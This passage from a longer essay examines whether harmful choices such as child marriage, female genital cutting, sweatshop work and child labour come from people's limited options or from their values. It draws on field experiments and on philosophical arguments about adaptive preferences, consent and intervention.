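### Cooking oil and empowerment in Bangladesh

In *A Signal to End Child Marriage*, Buchmann, Field and colleagues (2023) directly compared a change in options with an attempt to change girls themselves. They randomly assigned communities in Bangladesh to a financial incentive, an empowerment programme, both or neither. The incentive was cooking oil worth about $16 a year, for families whose teenage daughters stayed unmarried until the legal age of 18. The empowerment programme brought girls together for six months to help them with schoolwork and teach them about their rights and how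 to negotiate.

Girls who were eligible for the oil for two years were 19 per cent less likely to marry underage. The empowerment programme did not reduce underage marriage.

$16 a year is very little compared with the cost of a wedding or of keeping a daughter at home, so this result doesn't clearly show that parents' options, rather than their preferences, explain early marriage. According to the researchers, many grooms' families want a socially conservative bride but can't easily tell who is one. Conservative families have less to gain from waiting and tend to marry their daughters early, so grooms' families suspect that a girl who is still unmarried at 17 is not conservative. Parents who would like to wait may then marry their daughter early anyway, because waiting would hurt her marriage prospects.

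The oil weakens this signal. Once some conservative families wait to collect it, a girl who is still single at 17 no longer looks so unusual. That makes it safer for other families to wait too, including some that get no oil. The researchers found this effect among girls outside the scheme, as their model predicted.

If they are right, many of these parents married their daughters early as an adaptive choice, because the alternative was a worse marriage later. But their options were bad because of what other families wanted in a bride, so values in the village still contributed to early marriage.

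The failure of the empowerment programme is weaker evidence than it seems. Parents usually arrange these marriages, so a girl could come to want a later wedding and still have no say in it. A programme aimed at parents, or at the families of grooms, might have had a different result. The oil incentive did not prevent most underage marriages, possibly because it was so small or because some parents do want their daughters to marry young.

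There is also evidence that teaching can change behaviour as well as opinions. *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes* (Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran, 2022) evaluated two years of classroom discussion about gender equality in the Indian state of Haryana. Students' attitudes became more supportive of equality by a modest 0.18 standard deviations, and students also reported treating girls and women more equally. Both effects persisted two years later. Nobody received money through the lessons, so the students' values must have been part of the reason for their earlier behaviour. However, the evidence on behaviour is mostly self-reported, and students who have had two years of such lessons know which answers their teachers would like.

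### What Saudi men believed about their neighbours

A false belief can limit people's options as well as their understanding of them. In Saudi Arabia, husbands have usually had the final say on whether their wives take a job. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, asked 500 young married men in Riyadh whether women should be free to work outside the home. About 87 per cent privately said yes. On average, the men guessed that only about 63 per cent of the others in the room, who came from the same area, would agree.

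The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure. Every man could choose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among men who had not heard the figure, 23 per cent chose the service, compared with 32 per cent of those who had.

Three to five months later, the researchers contacted the men again. Of the wives whose husbands had not heard the true figure, about 6 per cent had applied for a job outside the home and 1 per cent had been to an interview. Of the wives whose husbands had heard it, 16 per cent had applied and 6 per cent had been to an interview. The share with a job outside the home was only slightly higher in this second group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

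The experiment corrected the men's mistaken belief about what their neighbours would think, so they expected less harm to their reputations if their wives worked. It gave them no new reason to value that work. For the wives, it changed what they were able to do. At least some of them applied for jobs as soon as their husbands' beliefs about other men had changed, though someone who had seen them at home the year before might have said that they preferred not to work.

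Mistakes of this kind are common. In *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (2023), Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues surveyed people in 60 countries. In the less equal countries, people generally underestimated how many others, especially men, supported women's right to work. But correcting this mistake can only work where most people privately favour the change. In a town where 87 per cent of men opposed women working, publishing the true figure would probably make things worse.

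### Borrowers who still defer

If a woman's subordination came mainly from her options, we might expect her to abandon it once she had her own money. This hope is behind much of the enthusiasm for microcredit, small loans made without collateral to poor people, often women. Khader (2018), in *Some Thoughts About Women’s Empowerment*, asks why so many people find it so obvious that an independent income will empower women. She has seen advertisements that invite people to buy a poor woman a goat, or jute for making baskets.

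Some women who receive microcredit loans continue to defer to men. Khader notes the paradox that a woman in such a programme can raise her welfare and her standing in the community by subordinating herself. Ingram (2020), in *When Microcredit Doesn’t Empower Poor Women*, regards this as a puzzle for both Nussbaum and Baber. Baber would expect a woman with better options to take them, and Nussbaum would say that oppression has deformed what she wants. Neither view quite fits women who pretend to be subordinate so that they can keep the benefits of both the loan and seeming obedient.

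Before blaming these women's values, we should check whether the loan gave them better options. Rahman (1998) studied Grameen Bank borrowers in rural Bangladesh in *Micro credit initiatives for equitable and sustainable development*. The bank lends to groups whose members are jointly liable, and bank workers and other members put intense pressure on women to repay on time. Many kept up their payments by recycling loans, which left their households deeper in debt. Rahman found new forms of dominance over women and more violence. A woman in that position may defer to her husband more than before because she has more to fear.

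A randomized trial suggests the same. In *The Miracle of Microfinance?*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2015) followed 104 neighbourhoods in Hyderabad, India, half of which got a new microcredit branch. Some households invested more in their businesses, but the researchers found no effect on women's empowerment. If the loans did little to widen women's options, the women's continued deference doesn't show that options don't matter.

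The loans clearly helped some borrowers, and one of them provides a better test. The Center for Global Development describes Habibah, whom the researcher Helen Todd met in Bangladesh. Habibah made the decisions in a successful household. She observed purdah, the seclusion of women, and stayed away from public markets, so her husband and son served as her "hands and feet". She told them what to buy and sell and had them account for all of it when they came home.

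Someone who noticed only that Habibah stayed at home would miss how much power she had. She may have stayed in seclusion to protect her reputation, which she could do because her husband and son ran her errands. Or she may have thought it right for a woman to stay out of the market. After the loan, she still had to observe purdah to be respected, so we can't tell from her behaviour which explanation is true. To find out, we would need to see what she did when she could go to market without losing anyone's respect.

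Ingram thinks that pretence itself can do harm. In his account, a woman who lives by deceit has a divided consciousness, and it becomes harder to tell her rational choices from rationalizations. She may tell herself that she is only acting the good wife long after the act has begun to limit what she can imagine doing. This seriously challenges Engel's inference, because the options that made her pretend may no longer be the only thing that keeps her in that role. Ingram's claim is also hard to test, since a woman content to keep pretending and one who has come to believe in her part would behave alike.

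A woman's control over money may matter more than the amount. In *On Her Own Account*, Field, Pande and colleagues (2021) studied rural Indian women who had opened bank accounts. Some also received training and had their public works wages paid into their own accounts instead of their husbands'. These women went on to do more paid work, both in the public works scheme and for private employers, than women who had only opened accounts. Three years later, they also held more liberal views about whether women should work.

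The new arrangement changed the women's options first, but by the end of the study their values had changed too. Someone who met them only then might think they worked because of their views, while someone who knew about the accounts might think the money was the reason. By that time, both could have been keeping the women in work.

### Female genital cutting

Parents who have their daughters' genitals cut are usually trying to do what is best for them. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, the political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) proposed a reason why even parents who dislike the practice may feel bound to continue it. If men's families expect a bride to have been cut, an uncut girl may not find a husband, and in many places a woman without a husband has no livelihood. Her parents then have to choose between her bodily safety and her future security. On this account, cutting is a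 *convention*, which each family follows because the others do.

A little algebra shows what follows from this. Let *q* be the share of families that cut their daughters, *b* the loss to an uncut girl's marriage prospects if every other family cuts, and *h* the harm of cutting. If the loss grows in proportion to *q*, parents will cut when

*bq* > *h*, which means *q* > *h*/*b*.

Suppose *h* is 4 and *b* is 10. Whenever more than 40 per cent of families cut, every other family is better off cutting too, and the rate climbs to 100 per cent. Below 40 per cent, it falls to zero. No family can escape alone, but a large enough group could by agreeing to stop together. Mackie thought this was how foot-binding ended in China, where parents joined associations and pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

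Under this account, if all families have the same threshold, nearly everyone in a community should cut or nearly no one should. In *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015) tested this prediction in 45 communities in Gezira state, Sudan. People may lie about cutting, but families there put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, so the researchers looked for traces of it on girls starting school.

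They found no such divide. The estimated rates were spread across the whole range between the two extremes. Many parents who had their daughters cut could see neighbours who had refused, so it is doubtful that these parents were all trapped in a practice they wanted to abandon.

A defender of the convention account could reply that families have different thresholds. Some parents might cut their daughters only if almost everyone else did, and others even if hardly anyone did. The rate among such families could settle at 30 or 70 per cent, with each family still responding to its neighbours. But one likely reason for the different thresholds is that some families value the practice itself more than others do. A village may also contain separate marriage circles, so that a neighbour's uncut daughter has suitors who would never consider one's own daughter.

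Marriage may not be the main reward. In *Dynamics of change in the practice of female genital cutting in Senegambia*, Shell-Duncan and colleagues (2011) found that cutting there had more to do with relations among women than with marriage. Being cut showed other women that a girl respected her elders and deserved a place in their network. For a young wife in a household full of her husband's female relatives, that place can be a basic need. If a mother wants it for her daughter, an outsider might record her wish as a traditional value, even though she is thinking about who will help her daughter in childbirth.

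In *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions* (2020), Efferson, Vogt and Fehr used models to show that when some families stop cutting, the change can spread to almost no others or to nearly all of them, depending on how families differ. Public pledges are therefore a good plan where most parents are waiting for others to stop first, but not where many parents want to cut.

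The same research group has also tried to change attitudes directly. For *Changing cultural attitudes towards female genital cutting*, Vogt, Zaid and colleagues (2016) made films for Sudanese audiences about an extended family that argues over whether to cut its girls. One version of the plot dealt with the values behind the practice, another with whether uncut girls could marry, and a third with both. The films improved viewers' attitudes towards uncut girls, and the effect of one of them was relatively lasting. But the researchers measured attitudes by how quickly people paired pictures of uncut girls with good and bad words. A mother could show a better attitude on that test and still have her daughter cut, because the film did not improve the girl's chances of marrying.

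## What follows for helping and for respect

Someone who wants to stop a person from making a harmful choice can add a better option, remove the one she takes, or try to change her mind, as the makers of the Sudanese films did. A badly chosen response can leave her worse off.

Suppose three officials want the hungry woman to eat properly. The first gets her husband a higher wage. The second forbids wives to eat small meals and sends an inspector to watch. The third enrols her in a class that teaches wives to put themselves first. As before, *a* is eating little and keeping the wage, *b* is eating enough and losing it, and *c* is eating enough and keeping it. She prefers *c* to *a*, and *a* to *b*.

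| Response | Her menu | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | {*a*, *b*} | She eats little. |
| Higher wage | {*a*, *b*, *c*} | She eats properly and the wage continues. |
| Ban on small meals | {*b*} | She eats properly and her husband loses his job. |
| Class | {*a*, *b*} | She eats little as before or, if the class changes her ranking, eats properly and her husband loses his job. |

The inspector can truthfully report that she now eats full meals, but by her own ranking she is worse off. If *V*(*M*) is again the utility of the best option in menu *M*, then taking away the option she chose, *x*, can't raise that value, and adding an option *y* can't lower it:

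*V*(*M* without *x*) ≤ *V*(*M*) ≤ *V*(*M* with *y*).

Enoch makes the same point about the woman who becomes a man's third wife because her community offers her nothing better. Taking that option away from her without changing what makes it her best one would be "adding insult to injury".

Taking away the option a person chose can help her if she is wrong about the others. If the police had made Vasanti leave her violent husband, she would have found out that her family would take her in. But a friend could have asked the family first and told her the answer, which would have left her no worse off if they had said no.

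### Why the comparison protects her

The objection to the inspector depends on what the woman prefers. The ban leaves her with something she ranks lower only if she ranks eating little above losing the wage. So anyone who accepts Engel's argument must grant that she prefers small meals to her other options, even if they deny that she prefers small meals.

Without the comparison, an official who reads that she doesn't prefer small meals may think that a ban would take nothing from her.

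The argument is weaker if she has no ranking. Suppose she can't say whether hunger or her neighbours' contempt is worse, and an official takes away one of the two options. It isn't clear that he has left her with something she ranks lower, but he has made a decision she will have to live with. Enoch thinks actively choosing the least bad option has a value that merely ending up with it lacks, because even the very bad parts of a life can be important to its story. That is a reason to let her decide, whether or not she has a settled ranking.

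Enoch allows that fighting an oppressive system may sometimes require taking away some people's best available option.

### The case for leaving sweatshop jobs alone

The same reasoning appears in the debate over sweatshops, factories with low pay and harsh or dangerous conditions. Zwolinski (2007), in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, argues as follows:

1. Most sweatshop workers choose their jobs, although they have very few options.
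2. This is strong evidence that they rank the job above their other options.
3. That ranking is strong evidence that taking the job away would harm them.
4. Their choice is plausibly autonomous enough that taking the job away would also violate their autonomy.
5. All else being equal, it is wrong to harm people or violate their autonomy.
6. Therefore, all else being equal, it is wrong to take the job away.

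Zwolinski accepts that a worker may have no intrinsic desire for sweatshop labour and still prefer it to her alternatives. To show that even a very unfree choice matters, he imagines a kidnapper who asks his prisoner which of two meals she prefers and then gives her the other. She didn't choose freely, but she told him what she preferred, so ignoring it wrongs her again.

The argument counts against import bans and boycotts that put people out of work, and against rules on pay or safety if they cost so much that factories close or move. It does not count against trying to talk workers out of taking the jobs, or opening a better factory next door to compete for them. It also does not show that sweatshop owners treat their workers permissibly. Zwolinski claims only that people who want to remove the jobs have to justify doing so.

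### Unjust background conditions

Critics often reply that desperate people don't choose freely. Zwolinski quotes John Miller's phrase "coercion of economic necessity" and answers that even if poverty coerces people, taking away their best remaining option coerces them further. This is a convincing objection to a ban that offers workers nothing else, but not to giving them something better.

A more damaging reply is that a new factory may close off other options. It may drive local firms out of business, or its owners may get the government's help in keeping unions out. Zwolinski cites a 2000 report by El Salvador's labour ministry that covered 229 export factories with about 85,000 workers and found no union with a collective contract. Employers there fired and blacklisted workers who tried to organise. A woman who takes a job in such a factory ranks it above her remaining options, but she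 may rank it below the unionised job she could otherwise have had.

Zwolinski accepts that if sweatshops also remove options, we would have to compare those with the options they provide. This makes the factories harder to defend, but it does not yet justify closing them, because closing a factory does not bring back the local firm it ruined. Protecting union organisers from dismissal could restore an option without removing another.

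An employer can also wrong a worker while giving him a job that benefits him. In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci describes an owner who pays an employee too little to meet his basic needs, although she could pay more and still make a profit. The employee correctly concludes that the job is his best option, and that he would have nothing better if her business didn't exist.

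Blaming this owner seems to imply that hiring the worker is worse than ignoring him, even though the worker is better off with the job. Those who reject that conclusion accept the *nonworseness claim*, that a deal which benefits both sides and has their consent can't be morally worse than no deal. Zwolinski makes a similar objection to Denis Arnold, who thinks companies must pay their suppliers' workers a living wage. On Arnold's view, a company does wrong if it pays workers abroad badly but not if it hires nobody there, even if the workers would rather have the badly paid jobs than none.

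But the owner could also have paid more. The employee's choice shows that he ranks the job above unemployment, which is not a reason to pay him the lower wage when she could afford the higher one.

Defenders of sweatshops sometimes claim more than workers' choices can support. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Answering the Left-Libertarian Critique of Sweatshops*, which introduces a paper by Zwolinski and Ben Powell, cites workers' eagerness to take the jobs, and what they say about the jobs, as evidence of a "strong preference". Taking a job shows that a worker prefers it to her alternatives, but not by how much. If the job is only slightly better than selling vegetables in the street, losing it would do her little harm.

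### Job offers in Ethiopia

A randomised trial in Ethiopia gives some evidence of how much these jobs are worth to the people who take them. Blattman and Dercon (2016), in *Occupational Choice in Early Industrializing Societies*, followed nearly 1,000 applicants for low-skilled jobs at a bottling plant, a shoe factory, a textile and garment factory, a flower farm and a vegetable farm. Most were young women who had been out of work for at least a month. The researchers randomly assigned about a third to receive a job offer and another third to receive five days of business training and a $300 grant. The rest, a control group, received neither.

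Nearly a third of the people with job offers either never started or quit within a month, and 77 per cent had quit by the end of the year. Many left before they found other work. They described the jobs as difficult, badly paid and rigid, and complained of hazards such as chemicals.

| After about a year | Job offer | Control | Grant and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked in any factory or commercial farm | 32% | 20% | 9% |
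| Effect on earnings, compared with control | No clear change | – | About a third higher |

The job offer had a worrying effect on health. Among people offered a job, 7.3 per cent reported great difficulty with simple activities such as lifting heavy things or walking a short distance, compared with 4 per cent of the control group. Those offered a job had spent only about three more months in industrial work than the control group.

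These results cast doubt on the inference that people who rank a job first will be harmed if they don't get it. Every participant had applied for a factory job, but a year later those who weren't offered one were, on average, healthier and no poorer than those who were. Many had found informal work, which seemed to pay more per hour, though it was less steady.

The trial does not show that a ban would be harmless. People in the control group could still take industrial jobs, and 43 per cent did at some point in the year. The researchers also measured incomes only after 11 and 13 months, so they would have missed any help the job gave in the first weeks, when people most needed it. Blattman and Dercon conclude in the published version, *The Impacts of Industrial and Entrepreneurial Work on Income and Health* (2018), that applicants largely took the jobs to cope with adverse shocks. A person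 may need such a job for only a few weeks and still be much worse off without it.

The grant more than halved the share of people in industrial work without forbidding anyone to do it. Many applicants evidently preferred working for themselves once they had some capital, which an observer could not have learned by watching them queue for factory jobs.

The gain was modest, about $1 a week on top of $3, and it did not last. *Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth* (Blattman, Dercon and Franklin, 2019) found that after five years the groups had become almost alike in work, income and health. A single grant improved people's options for a while, but a lasting improvement seems to take more.

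### When a ban can improve the menu

Banning the option a person chose leaves her worse off if her other options stay the same. But a ban that applies to many people at once can change wages, and so everybody's other options. Basu and Van, in *The Economics of Child Labor* (1998), showed how this could happen in a model whose two main assumptions are that parents send their children to work only when the family's other income is very low, and that employers can use children in place of adults.

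The following is a simplified version with invented numbers. A village has 100 families, each with one adult and two children. A child does half as much work as an adult for half the pay. Parents keep their children at home if an adult earns at least $5 a day. If *L* is the amount of labour on offer, counted in adult days, employers pay an adult

*w* = 12 − *L*/20.

If only the adults work, *L* is 100 and the wage is $7. That is above $5, so parents keep their children at home and the wage stays at $7. If everyone works, the children add another 100 adult days, so *L* is 200 and the wage is $2. That is below $5, so parents send their children to work, which keeps the wage at $2. Economists call each of these self-sustaining outcomes an *equilibrium*.

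In the bad equilibrium, the adult earns $2 and each of the two children earns $1, so the family has $4. A family that kept its children at home would have only $2, because one family is too small to affect the wage. Every family may therefore prefer the good equilibrium and still send its children to work. If everyone obeys a ban on child labor, the adult wage rises to $7, and no parent then wants to break the ban.

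Now consider a poorer village with the same families, where employers pay *w* = 4 − *L*/100.

| Village | Who works | Adult wage | Family income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | Everyone | $2 | $4 |
| Richer | Adults only | $7 | $7 |
| Poorer | Everyone | $2 | $4 |
| Poorer | Adults only | $3 | $3 |

In the poorer village, a ban cuts each family's income from $4 to $3. Parents there would send their children back to work as soon as they could, because $3 is less than $5. Before the ban, wages and child labour are the same in both villages, so nobody could tell from the parents' choices which village a ban would help. To find out, a government would need to know how much employers would raise wages if labour became scarce.

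A badly enforced ban can also hurt people in the richer village. If inspectors keep the children of only ten families out of work, *L* falls to 190 and the adult wage rises to $2.50. Those ten families live on $2.50 instead of $4, while the other families' incomes rise to $5. But once more than 60 families keep their children at home, the adult wage passes $5 and the remaining families do the same without inspectors.

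A boycott by foreign customers works differently because it reduces what employers can pay. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of Child Labor* (2003), a summary of Basu's work, explains that children who work to bring their family up to a minimum income have to work longer when their pay falls. A child who must earn $2 a day has to work four hours at 50 cents an hour, but five hours at 40 cents.

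In *The Economics of Child Labor*, a comment on the model, Swinnerton and Rogers point out that it also depends on who gets the profits. In the richer village's bad equilibrium, the wage formula implies that employers make $1,000 a day. Dividing this equally would give each family $10, enough to keep every child at home. Sharing the profits would therefore end child labour there without a ban, though employers would presumably fight it.

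The model also assumes that parents dislike sending their children to work. Marginal Revolution reports that adults who worked as children are more likely to send their own children to work, even after adjusting for income. These parents may see child labor as normal, or they may have missed the schooling that would have given them better options. If they see it as normal, higher wages alone might not stop all of them from sending their children to work.

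### Sensible choices that keep options poor

In the child-labour model, families make one another poorer by doing what is best for themselves. In *Oppression By Choice*, Cudd (1994) argues that a social structure can be oppressive even if it results from people's voluntary, informed and rational choices. Her example is a couple, Larry and Lisa, who are equally able and want an equal marriage.

Suppose Larry earns $50,000 a year and Lisa earns $40,000, because employers pay women less. They have a child, and one of them has to stay at home. The family would lose $10,000 more a year if Larry stayed, so Lisa gives up her job, even though neither of them thinks a woman belongs at home.

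After a few years at home, Lisa could earn much less than before if she went back to work. She depends on Larry's income, so she would lose more than he would if she left him. When many couples make the same decision, employers come to expect women to leave and become less willing to train and promote them. The next couple then faces the same gap in pay and has the same reason to keep the woman at home.

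Forbidding Lisa to stay at home would take away the family's best arrangement without raising her pay. Trying to change her mind would be pointless, since she already believes in equality. Equal pay would remove the couple's financial reason for having her be the one who stays at home, and cheap childcare might let them both keep working. If fathers took as much time off as mothers, employers would have less reason to expect women in particular to leave.

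Cudd's account shows a limit of the argument from workers' choices. Zwolinski thinks that autonomous choices deserve protection at least when they largely concern the chooser. Lisa's choice is good for her family, but thousands of choices like hers together make other women's options worse. Her preference is a reason not to make her go back to work, but it doesn't justify leaving women's pay as it is.

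How much this matters depends on how strongly employers react to what mothers do. If most of the pay gap has other causes, it might hardly change even if couples like Larry and Lisa changed their habits.

### Whom to believe

Officials who want to improve people's options have to ask them what is wrong with the ones they have. A mother who says that she couldn't feed her daughter has told the official what he most needs to know. If he treats her explanation as a symptom of a deformed preference, he will offer her counselling instead of the food she needs. He will also commit the testimonial injustice that *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* warns of.

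Prejudice can also make people miss evidence that doesn't fit what they expect. Khader recounts how Sondra Hale presented a paper on Sudanese women to an American audience. These women had done comparatively well in employment and political representation in the 1960s, but the audience became so fixated on genital cutting that it couldn't consider the rest of Hale's evidence.

But Begon warns in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that if we take people's satisfaction at face value, we may fail to recognise mistreatment because nobody complains. Similarly, if we describe every woman who eats little as making the best of a bad situation, we will miss those whose upbringing has also harmed their values, by teaching them that they deserve no more.

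Begon argues that it need not insult someone to say she can't see the real causes of some of her preferences, since this is true of nearly everyone. A hungry woman may know better than anyone how to get through the month on one wage, yet have little idea what wage her husband could fairly demand. An official can believe what she says about getting through the month without treating her low expectations as the limit of what she is owed.

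Some Western feminists have feared that respecting women's choices in other cultures means keeping quiet about their oppression. Khader replies that the useful question is what would reduce oppression in the conditions these women face. On that approach, someone can accept that a woman's bargain with patriarchy is sensible and still object to its terms.

Enoch thinks that if injustice has shaped a woman's preference for going hungry, and she acts on it when better options are open to her, respect for her autonomy gives others no reason to leave that choice alone. He calls this conclusion dangerous. It doesn't mean that anyone should interfere, because interventions often fail and do damage, and it is hard to know how a preference arose.

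Enoch therefore recommends some modesty, but observes that non-interference is not always safer. Adding an option is often safer than forbidding the choice or ignoring it, because officials can offer more food before they know why a woman eats little. If she leaves it, she has lost nothing, and someone can still talk to her. Food costs money, though, and officials may find it cheaper to attribute her hunger to her attitudes.

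### What she has consented to

Consent, like preference, involves a comparison. In Enoch's account, a person who takes the best of several bad options consents to that option rather than the others, but not to having only those options. A woman who becomes a man's third wife because her community would shun her for staying single may have consented to marrying rather than staying single. Her consent does not justify the community in leaving her with that choice.

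Suppose a careless driver crushes a man's leg, and the man accepts a surgeon's offer to amputate it to save his life. His consent permits the surgeon to operate, even though the man hates the operation and his only alternative is death, but it does not excuse the driver.

A robber also offers two options, and his victim consents to the better one, but in Enoch's example handing over a wallet does not make it the robber's property. The robber created the danger to profit from it, while the surgeon found the man already hurt. So whether consent gives someone permission to act depends partly on whether they made the other options bad.

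The sweatshop owner may resemble either of them. If he had no part in making his workers poor, their consent permits him to employ them and direct their work, as the patient's consent permits the surgeon to operate. Their consent doesn't show that the pay is fair, just as the patient's consent doesn't show that the surgeon's fee is fair. If the owner has blacklisted everyone who tried to form a union, he has helped to make the alternatives bad, and he can't defend his wages by saying that his workers have nowhere better to go.

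Consent based on a preference that injustice has shaped is weaker still. Enoch imagines that the teenager who loved music gives away her instruments because someone lied to her about her talent. Her permission may not have the full force of consent, even if the person who takes the instruments did not tell the lie. But a government that doubts a woman's consent to her marriage may do harm by prosecuting her husband, especially if she depends on his income. Enoch adds that if the state owes its citizens the conditions for an autonomous life, it has already failed a woman by the time she has to decide whether to starve herself.
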